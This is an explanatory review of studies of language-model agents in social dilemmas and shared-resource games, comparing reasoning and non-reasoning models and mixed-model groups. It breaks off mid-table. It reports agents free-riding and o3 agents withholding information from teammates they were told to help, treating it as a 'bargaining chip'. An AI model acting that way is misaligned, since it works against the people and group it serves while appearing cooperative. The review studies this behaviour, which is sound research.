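# Cooperation among language-model agents of unequal ability

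## Social dilemmas and the ways language-model agents can be unequal

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to make decisions. People increasingly use these agents to negotiate, coordinate and decide on their behalf. Different people pick different models, so an agent can easily encounter one that reasons better or worse, cooperates more or less readily, or holds more power. Researchers study these encounters mostly through social dilemmas, which are situations where each agent gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates than if everyone does.

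Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) set up one such encounter in *OpenSocialJax*. Five agents share a small grid world, and each runs on a different model: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, and three open-source models, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Agents earn points only by collecting apples, which grow only while a shared river is clean enough, so each agent would do best if the other four did the cleaning. Claude's agent kept cleaning, did most of the work, and earned far fewer points than Claude agents did in a group of five copies.

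The weaker models may have exploited a stronger one, or Claude's agent may have been more willing to clean for reasons that had little to do with its ability. The five models differ in both ability and willingness to clean, so the result fits either explanation. Telling the two apart requires looking carefully at what the game was, what the experimenters measured and how the agents differed.

### How a language model plays a game

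A language model takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A surrounding program, usually called a harness, runs the game and records its history. Each round, the harness writes a prompt containing the rules and the history so far, sends it to the model, finds the action in the reply, calculates the payoffs from everyone's actions, and adds the outcome to the next prompt.

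The working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) prints its prompts in full. The agent reads that it is one of four participants, that it receives 20 tokens each round, and that every token anyone puts in a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. It has to end its reply with a single number between 0 and 20, which is the number of tokens it puts in. From the second round on, the prompt also lists past contributions and the agent's payoff. In one example, the agent put in 12 tokens, the others put in 10, 14 and 8, and the agent earned 25.6.

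Describing an experiment as "the model played a public goods game" leaves out much about the harness, such as what agents remember, what goal they are given, and whether they can talk. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent five rounds of history but shuffles the other players' labels every round, so an agent can't punish a particular player for what it did earlier. Its prompt states no goal. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) casts each agent as a named fisherman with a list of dated memories, gives it the goal of earning as much as possible over the long run, and lets the fishermen talk every month. The agents in the apple world see an 11-by-11 patch of cells around them, write their own notes, and can't talk.

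Studies also differ in how they handle a reply that makes no sense. Guo and colleagues leave the agent standing still for that step. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ask again up to twice and then record the decision as non-cooperation. Under either rule, a model that is merely bad at following the reply format will look lazy or selfish, so a difference in ability can appear in the data as a difference in willingness to cooperate. Han and colleagues keep this distortion small by capping such cases at 2% of decisions in each batch of games.

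### The prisoner's dilemma and Nash equilibrium

The smallest social dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use, the payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

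Suppose two players each start with 1 unit. A player who cooperates gives up that unit, and the other player receives 2. A player who defects keeps it. If the other player cooperates, a defector gets 3 instead of 2, and if the other player defects, a defector gets 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better by one unit either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

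A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one per player, at which no player can do better by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. If only one player switches to cooperation, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who switches alone goes from 2 to 3. A Nash equilibrium can be bad for everybody, and real players often don't choose it. This argument covers only a single play. When the same players expect to meet again, cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

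### The public goods game

A public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each player gets some money and decides how much of it to put in a common pot; the experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all players, whatever each of them put in. With four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, a player's payoff is

payoff = (20 − own contribution) + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions) ÷ 4

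A token in the pot therefore returns 0.4 to the player who contributed it, a loss of 0.6, but gives the group 1.6 in total. Any multiplier above 1 and below the number of players produces this conflict.

| Who contributes 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three of the four | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One of the four | 8 | 28 | 92 |
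| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

A free-rider is a player who benefits from the others' contributions without contributing. A player who starts free-riding in a fully cooperative group gains 12 tokens, going from 32 to 44, and each of the other three loses 8. The bottom row is the Nash equilibrium, since a player who contributes alone drops from 20 tokens to 8.

These numbers come from research on people. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, used the same game with groups of four at a German university. According to Teo's summary of the experiments, human players start by contributing about half their tokens, then slowly give less, moving towards the equilibrium of contributing nothing.

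Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found more free-riding among reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Their game keeps the 20 tokens and the multiplier of 1.6 but has seven agents. If all seven share one pot, a token returns only about 0.23 to its giver, so the temptation to free-ride is stronger than in the four-player game. Comparisons of contribution rates across groups of different sizes need to correct for this difference in return.

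### The common-pool resource

In the third game, agents take from a common-pool resource instead of giving. This is a shared stock, such as fish, that regrows if harvested moderately and collapses if overused. The version most used with language models is the fishery from Piatti and colleagues' GovSim simulation. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately and simultaneously decide how much to catch, then see everyone's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the cap of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months.

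From a full lake the agents can take 50 tons together, or 10 each, because the remaining 50 double back to 100. More generally, the sustainable harvest is half of whatever is in the lake. Suppose each agent takes 12 tons a month instead of 10. After the first month's catch, 40 tons remain, which double to 80. After the second, 20 remain, which double to 40. In the third month the agents ask for 60 tons but there are only 40, so the simulation hands out the last fish at random and the lake is empty after a quarter of the available time.

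The incentive to overfish is much like the incentive not to contribute to the pot. Below the cap, a ton left in the lake becomes two tons next month, but one agent's equal share of that is only 0.4 tons, less than the ton it could catch now. The fishery differs from a single round of the public goods game because an overfisher also reduces its own future catch. Even a wholly selfish agent has reason to hold back if it plans far enough ahead and expects the others to hold back too. A group can therefore wreck the lake because its members are greedy, plan badly, or correctly expect each other to overfish, and the catch figures look the same in all three cases.

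### Survival, efficiency and equality

Piatti and colleagues score runs in several ways, and most later work with the fishery uses their measures. Survival time is the number of months the resource lasts, up to twelve. Survival rate is the share of runs that reach month twelve.

Efficiency compares the group's total catch with the 600 tons it could have taken by harvesting 50 tons every month for a year. The score is capped at 100%. A group that empties the lake in the first month has taken 100 tons and scores 16.7%, which is what Llama-3-8B, a small model, scored in the tests. A group that takes 25 tons a month survives the whole year but scores only 50%, a shortfall that would be missed if only survival were measured.

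Researchers use the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly the agents share the proceeds. It is 0 when all receive the same and approaches 1 when one receives everything. It equals the sum of the payoff differences between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, divided by twice the number of agents times the total payoff. In the public goods game with one free-rider, the payoffs are 44, 24, 24 and 24. The free-rider differs from each of the other three by 20, so the differences sum to 2 × 3 × 20 = 120. The total payoff is 116, so the coefficient is 120 ÷ (2 × 4 × 116), or about 0.13. GovSim defines equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which would be about 0.87 in this example.

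A high equality score does not show that a group cooperated. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone contributes to the pot, but also when nobody contributes and everyone earns 20 tokens. Llama-3-70B destroyed the resource in the first month of every run and still scored 90.7% on equality, close to the 94.4% of GPT-4o, whose groups lasted 9.3 months on average. For groups with two kinds of agent, the payoff gap, or the difference between what the two kinds earn, is often more informative. In the free-rider example, the gap is 20 tokens.

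### Capability, behavioural profile and position

Agents can differ in capability, meaning how well a model reasons and carries out tasks, as measured by benchmarks or by its rank within a model family. People usually mean capability when they call one agent stronger than another.

They can also differ in behavioural profile: a model's stable tendencies in games, such as how much it contributes, punishes or deceives. Profiles can differ with no difference in capability at all. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents share a resource for three months and then added a fifth, also GPT-4o, with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The survival rate was 33.3%, against 53.3% in ordinary GPT-4o groups, and equality fell from 94.4% to 71.7%. Every agent in the group was equally clever. (The test isn't perfectly clean, since the newcomer also hadn't seen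 the first three months.)

The word "stable" in that definition needs checking each time. Han and colleagues had five commercial models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each against a copy of itself, and multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, although classical game theory predicts no change because the incentives stay the same. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. At the smallest stakes, all five models cooperated more after the line "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". A profile measured in one game with one prompt may not carry over to another game or prompt, so it is risky to describe a model as "cooperative" without naming the game.

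An agent's position is what the rules give it regardless of ability: its endowment, place in the order of moves, information and rights over a resource. The trust game in Tewolde and colleagues gives the two players different positions, even when both are copies of the same model. One can invest and the other can share the returns. If both cooperate, they get 10 each. If the investor cooperates and the partner keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the partner 20. If neither cooperates, they get 4 each, and if only the partner is willing to cooperate, the investor gets 6 and the partner 2. The partner therefore always earns more by keeping the returns. The investor earns more by investing if the partner shares, but risks getting 0 instead of 4 if the partner doesn't.

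### What each kind of group can test

In a same-model group, the standard design, every agent runs on the same language model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the GovSim fishery, explains that using one model per team rules out differences in capability, which could by themselves create leadership, deference or exploitation. Comparing a group of one model with a group of another shows how each model does with copies of itself, but not how it would act with the other model. Even copies can become unequal. In the river game, Guo and colleagues found that for nearly every model, the cleaning became concentrated among fewer of the five copies as the trials went on.

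Mixed groups, whose agents run on two or more different models, test how those models affect each other. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) put DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in the same fishery, first four to one and then two to three. They wanted to see whether a model that sustains the resource could lead one that doesn't to do so, or be led to overuse it. The design's weakness is that swapping one model for another changes capability and behavioural profile together. Experimenters can at least control for position by rotating which model takes which seat, as Guo and colleagues did. Guo and colleagues also ran every model in a group of its own copies. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether an agent behaves differently in a mixed group or would have behaved the same way in any group.

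An experiment can assign unequal roles to copies of the same model, for example by giving one copy more money or control over the stock. Only the roles differ, so a consistent payoff gap between them comes from the rules and how the model responds to those rules. This is good evidence of how power or wealth affects cooperation, but it doesn't test how a more capable agent treats a less capable one.

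Capability is the hardest of the three to vary alone, because nobody knows how to make a model reason better without also changing its tendencies. The closest substitutes are comparisons within one model family. Teo compares Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues run o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Both approaches remove differences between vendors in training data and method, but using a larger model or more reasoning effort may still change the model's tendencies.

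## Whether more capable models cooperate less among their own kind

Several research groups have reported that language models cooperate less as they get better at reasoning. If that held generally, better agents would make better decisions for their owners and still leave everybody worse off. Nearly all the evidence comes from groups of agents running the same model, or from a single model making one choice about partners it never interacts with. It therefore concerns how a model behaves by default and doesn't address whether strong agents exploit weak ones.

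Whether more capable models cooperate less among their own kind depends on how researchers define "more capable". Models trained to reason have cooperated less than models in the same family without that training, far less in some families and slightly less in others. Larger models have mostly cooperated better than smaller ones. A model's general rank has predicted very little about how well it cooperates.

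### Making one model think before it chooses

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. They concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect, though other researchers still dispute this interpretation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) looked for the same pattern in language models.

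In the first experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without special reasoning training, played one round of a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either puts them all in the pot or keeps them all. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only 50 points from its own 100. The prompt doesn't include a goal.

Li and Shirado ran each version of the game 100 times. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed 96% of the time. When it had to write out five or six reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it was 33%. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which cut contributions by 57.7%.

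The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the extra text must have caused the drop, but it is less clear that better reasoning did. In one five-step trial, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt contains no instruction to pursue self-interest. The four players together get 800 points if all contribute and 400 if nobody does, so equally careful reasoning toward a different goal would have led to contributing. Another weakness of the reflection test is that GPT-4o contributed so often at first that almost any change in its answers would have lowered the rate.

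### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models from four companies. Besides the public goods game, they used a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a passive partner.

| Model | Points given (dictator game) | Cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | Contributed (public goods) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
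| GPT-4o | 50 | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 47 | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking (reasoning) | 30 | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32 | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair and every game, but the size of the drop varied widely. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models almost never cooperated. DeepSeek-V3, which Li and Shirado classify as a non-reasoning model, already defected in most trials of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, so DeepSeek-R1 could not cooperate much less.

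Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most informative case because the same model can run with or without its thinking mode, while the other pairs are separate products. Li and Shirado assume that each pair shares its training data and algorithms because the release dates are close, but training a reasoning model changes more than the length of its answers. When Claude's thinking mode was turned on, contributions fell from 99 to 93 in 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop in the prisoner's dilemma, from 100 to 96, was statistically significant but tiny. Claude's gifts in the dictator game fell more clearly. A dictator doesn't need to predict a partner's move, so that drop looks like reduced generosity rather than better strategy.

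Turning thinking on and off tests only the effect of thinking at the moment of decision, so it would miss any effect that reasoning training had already had on the answers a model gives without thinking. There is little sign of such an effect in Claude, since it cooperated almost every time with thinking off.

Li and Shirado also tested whether models spend points to punish. In one game, player B gains 30 points by taking from player C, who loses 50, and the model can spend 6 points to remove 30 from B. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. Gemini's reasoning model punished 81 times, compared with 100 for its non-reasoning counterpart. But DeepSeek-R1 punished every time, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3. When a partner offered a share of 100 points, DeepSeek-R1 also demanded at least 22 or so, while DeepSeek-V3 would accept 10. So although the reasoning models all gave less,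 they were not consistently less willing to enforce norms.

### Repeated games between GPT-4o and o1

A model that defects once may cooperate more when it can see the consequences. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every mix from all GPT-4o to all o1, and had them play ten rounds. After each round the agents learned how many of the others had contributed, but they did not know how many rounds there would be.

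Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate, while cooperation in o1 groups stayed at around 20%. Over ten rounds, the GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points and the o1 groups 740. These figures are consistent with a group's total gain over what it would have earned if every member had kept everything, which can be at most 4,000. The o1 groups kept defecting even though they could see the results.

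In mixed groups, the two models' contributions moved closer together. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, especially with more o1 agents in the group, and o1 contributed more than it did among its own copies. GPT-4o's decline outweighed o1's increase. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at about 95% and o1 at 20%, an average of 57.5%, and the group ended below 50%. Li and Shirado also ran groups of four GPT-4o copies, which kept cooperating, so the decline in mixed groups must come from GPT-4o's interaction with o1.

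Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. This payoff gap between the models measures a difference in behaviour, not capability, because a one-line program that always keeps its points would also out-earn the contributors in its group.

### Choosing whether to allow punishment

People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute, so a model that free-rides in a game without punishment might cooperate more where others can punish it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game on a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. In each of fifteen rounds, seven copies of one model each choose between an institution with sanctions and one without, then contribute up to 20 tokens to their institution's pot. Members of the sanctioning institution can then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward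 or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes away three.

Each institution's pot is shared only among its members, so the incentive to free-ride depends on how many agents join. With two members, each contributed token returns 0.8 tokens to the contributor. An agent alone in its institution gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes, so even a wholly selfish agent should contribute everything.

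| Agents | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 92.9%, final rounds | near 0%, final rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
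| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four types by how their contributions changed over time. All four non-reasoning models were "increasingly cooperative", with contributions that started fairly high and then rose or held steady. o1-mini was "increasingly defecting". It left the sanctioning institution, and its contributions drifted towards zero. o3-mini at low and medium effort showed "no change" and kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were "unstable", swinging between cooperation and defection.

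Llama-3.3-70B matched the human average but used rewards and punishments differently. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Each punishment reduces the group's total earnings by four tokens, the one spent and the three lost, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. GPT-4o earned more per round than Llama-3.3-70B (48.1 tokens against 46.8) despite contributing five fewer tokens.

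The agents also had to justify each decision, and GPT-4o sorted the justifications into categories. Cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common among the increasingly cooperative models than among the defecting ones, which appealed more to Nash equilibrium and to the profits of free-riding. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". But an agent that has already decided to keep its tokens will justify keeping them, so the difference doesn't show that the reasoning came before the decision.

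All the reasoning models in this experiment came from OpenAI, while the others came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The fairest comparison is therefore among the three reasoning-effort settings of o3-mini. Contrary to the headline finding, the mean contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The high-effort figure comes from a single run in which almost a third of the contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, so the rise may not be real. The high-effort group also punished more and earned only 37 tokens per agent per round, less than the 40 each would have had if everyone had free-ridden and nobody had punished.

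### Telling inability from unwillingness

An agent that keeps its tokens in these games may be reasoning well about how to maximise its own payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game that removes this incentive to withhold help. Agents lose nothing by helping, so the game is not a social dilemma, and the researchers prompted every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

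Ten copies of one model work for twenty rounds, with 100 pieces of information scattered among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can send as many messages as they like, and an agent that passes on a piece keeps its own copy. An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits. Helping therefore raises the group's revenue without changing the helper's own.

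The right policy is for each agent to request everything it needs, send whatever others request, and submit a task once it has the pieces. Since a request in one round leads to a finished task in the next, ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in twenty rounds. A scripted program that followed this policy finished 204, which serves as the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 finished 34 tasks, or 17% of the ceiling, while the weaker o3-mini finished 103, or 50%.

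Across all eight models, though, capability had no clear relation to performance. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by Chatbot Arena scores, which come from people voting between models' answers, and found a correlation of 0.16. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, performed best, at 79%.

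A low score could mean that agents withheld information or that they were bad at asking for it and using it. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When requests were automated, the system asked for every missing piece, and the agent only had to answer others and submit its finished tasks, so a low score suggests unwillingness to share. When replies were automated, the system answered every request truthfully and immediately, so a low score suggests inability.

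| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Replies automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash readily answered requests but was poor at making them, so automating the requests nearly tripled its score. o3, by contrast, could run the whole process almost perfectly as long as it didn't depend on replies from other copies of itself.

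The agents' private notes support the claim that o3 was unwilling to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues searched them for explicit talk of withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first, and found it in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and seems to have treated the task as a market although there was nothing to trade. Another of its notes reads: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Agents keep the information they send, so that agent was wrong about the rules as well as uncooperative.

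The diagnosis is much weaker for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling because it reached only 17% with requests automated. Yet it reached 50% when it had to make the requests itself, and an unwilling agent should not do three times worse when its requests are sent automatically. Without automation, it answered 95% of requests. Only 0.1% of its notes mention withholding, even though the runs those notes come from averaged just 27 finished tasks. Automation sends a request to every listed holder of every missing piece, and the volume of messages may have overwhelmed it. The share of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted also dropped from 95% to 61%, and failing to submit its own finished work is a failure of competence. GPT-5-mini shows a similar but smaller drop. Automating requests separates inability from unwillingness only if the model can cope with the extra messages.

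### Protocols, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies, and the table below gives the change in finished tasks under each. The first column is for a prompt that includes the correct policy in three short instructions. The bonus pays an agent $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it shares. Limited visibility hides the other agents' revenues.

| Model | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
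| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |

If the diagnoses were right, the protocol should help models that lack competence, and the bonus should help those that lack willingness. o3 fits this prediction, since a small payment almost tripled its output, though only to 100 tasks, about half the ceiling. GPT-5-mini fits less well, because it had looked unwilling yet gained more from the protocol. But the protocol also addresses willingness, since it tells agents to send what others ask for. "Cooperate" may have been too vague for GPT-5-mini, while "send information to agents who requested it" was specific enough.

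Limited visibility more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, though only from 12 tasks to 25. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing other agents' revenues encourages weaker models to compete, and that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse without this information because it had been using it to coordinate. Both explanations are plausible, but this condition also removed system messages and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Claude's decline is also within the range of variation between runs.

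### Larger models kept the fish alive

The older fishery experiments suggest the opposite, that more capable models cooperate more. Piatti and colleagues introduced the shared lake in 2024, along with equivalent games about a pasture and a polluted river. Only some of the largest models ever kept a resource going for the full twelve months. GPT-4o did so in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. All the smaller models failed every time. Within the Claude 3 family, average survival time also rose with model size, from 1.0 months for Haiku to 1.3 for Sonnet and 6.9 for Opus.

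Piatti and colleagues argue that most models failed because they could not work out how their catch would affect the lake over time. Their main evidence is that agents preserved the resource significantly longer when given a prompt based on universalization, the moral rule of asking "what if everybody did this?" The prompt, as Curvo and colleagues reproduce it, states that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a specified amount. It therefore provides the result of a calculation as well as a moral appeal. Curvo and colleagues confirmed that small models fail without this help while large ones can succeed with or without it, although they ran only three simulations for each of the original models.

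Even a selfish agent has a reason to limit its catch in the fishery if it thinks ahead, but in a single anonymous round of a public goods game it would find only that contributing loses money. Better reasoning can therefore make a model more likely to cooperate in the fishery and to defect in the one-round game, even if its goals stay the same.

Which of two models cooperates more can depend on the game. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, yet Curvo and colleagues found it among the best at preserving fish. GPT-4o-mini contributed slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 in the game with sanctions but did much worse in the fishery.

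Piatti and colleagues compared only non-reasoning models of different sizes, so their fishery results don't directly contradict the results on reasoning models. To see both effects at once, researchers need to test many models of different sizes, with and without reasoning training, in the same games.

### Size and reasoning across 41 models

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) come closest to addressing this question in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They ran 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, through six games. They scored each model's behaviour from 0 (the best outcome for everyone) to 1 (the Nash equilibrium) and estimated how size, reasoning and prompting shifted the score.

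Larger models played modestly closer to the social optimum, by about 0.05 to 0.06 on the scale for a tenfold increase in parameters. Reasoning variants scored 0.02 closer to the selfish end, but the 95% interval runs from 0.07 more cooperative to 0.11 less. Asking a model to think step by step made no measurable difference, whereas Li and Shirado saw cooperation collapse in GPT-4o. Prompting agents to consider what the others were thinking moved them 0.035 towards the optimum.

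The average over six games includes the weakest-link game, the easiest of the six, which tests coordination and is not a social dilemma. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort in the group minus its own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each gets 10, and a player who drops to 9 gets 9, so nobody gains by lowering their effort alone. Models came near the optimum in 64% of weakest-link games, but in only 2.4% of public goods games and 0.5% of common-pool games. Larger models may be better at coordinating without being more willing to make a sacrifice.

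There is good evidence that several reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 defected far more than their makers' other models in games that reward defection, but the evidence doesn't support the general claim that more capable models cooperate less. In most of these comparisons, the models also differ in training and release date, and in some they come from different vendors. When researchers kept the model fixed and changed only how much it reasoned, contributions collapsed in GPT-4o, barely changed in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, if anything, rose in o3-mini. Results from newer models are mixed. Tewolde and colleagues again found defection in one-shot games, while copies of Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first among the same-model teams in the river game of Guo and colleagues.

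### Whether behaviour in games predicts teamwork

If capability predicts cooperation poorly, a model's record in games might give users information that benchmarks don't. Kumar and colleagues tested this by giving the same 41 models a more realistic job. Four teams of two or three agents, all running on the same model, analyse a dataset in sequence and write a scientific report, and the teams share one budget. The datasets are synthetic, so the correct findings are known. Over 17,388 runs, another language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

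Behaviour in the games predicted the scores even after Kumar and colleagues controlled for model size, reasoning training, and benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The most consistent predictor was a game in which agents draw on a shared pool to improve their own part of a joint product. Models that drew one standard deviation more wrote reports that scored 0.02 lower on accuracy, 0.16 lower on quality and 0.23 lower on completeness. This fits the idea that wasteful agents exhaust a team's budget. But drawing nothing also ruins the product, so drawing little isn't necessarily a sign of cooperation.

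Results from the other games were mixed. Models that chose higher effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but those reports were less complete and lower in quality. Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote higher-quality reports that were less accurate and less complete. Heavy extraction from a common pool was associated with much higher quality in the version without sanctions and much lower quality in the version with them. When two nearly identical measures have large opposite effects, it is often because the regression can't separate their effects.

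The number of runs also makes the results look firmer than they are, because a model's game scores are the same in all of its runs and the comparison therefore rests on 41 models. Kumar and colleagues call the relationship a predictive association rather than a causal effect. The games could still be useful for screening models, since all six take about a minute and a half, compared with ten minutes for one scientific report. But on these estimates, a user who picked the model that contributed most in the public goods game would tend to get a less accurate report.

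## What happens when different models share one group

When agents on different models share a group, one may lose by cooperating while another benefits. One may also change how another behaves, through its actions or messages. Payoffs are enough to show which agent lost by cooperating, but showing that one model changed another's behavior also requires comparing how each behaves in the mixed group with how it behaves among copies of itself.

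### The river and the orchard

Guo and colleagues paired their river game with an orchard game. In each, five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. Some rules are hidden but stay the same from trial to trial, so agents can use what they learned earlier.

In the river game, an agent has to make a tool before it can clean. It does this by picking up two basic tools, and only seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs affect the waste. Agents find out which ones work by trying them. The darkest waste takes three shots to clear, turning medium, then light, then into water. Waste slowly comes back, so some agent has to keep cleaning. Agents score only by collecting apples, which they can't do while they are at the river.

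In the orchard game, agents cooperate by leaving apples on the trees rather than by cleaning. Every tree starts with an apple. After an agent picks it, a new one usually grows within the trial if several apples are left nearby, rarely if one is left, and never if none are, so a patch that agents pick bare stays bare until the next trial. Each apple is worth up to one point, depending on its colour and ripeness, and agents learn these values by eating the apples.

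### Copies of one model

Each of eight models first played both games in a team of five copies of itself, with three runs per game. Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning by squaring each agent's share of the cleared waste, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. This "effective number of cleaners" is 5 if all five agents clean equally, and 2.5 if one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the others do 10% each.

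The number fell from trial to trial for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning to use the tools. A falling number may mean either free-riding or a sensible division of labour, and the total amount of cleaning helps to tell them apart. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high rate and their returns held up or rose, which looks like specialisation. Free-riding seems more likely in teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which cleaned less and earned less in later trials.

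Free-riding can be extreme even among copies of the same model. In the second trial of one run, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples and never went to the river, while another on its team cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing. The two had the same ability and prompt, so a large payoff gap in a mixed group doesn't by itself show that differences between the models caused it.

In the orchard, every team ran out of apples before the end of every trial. Claude's teams made them last much longer than the others did and earned the most. These are the same-model results for the five models that later played together:

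| Model | Points per agent | Points per apple | Eaten at the best-paying stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 72% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 52% |
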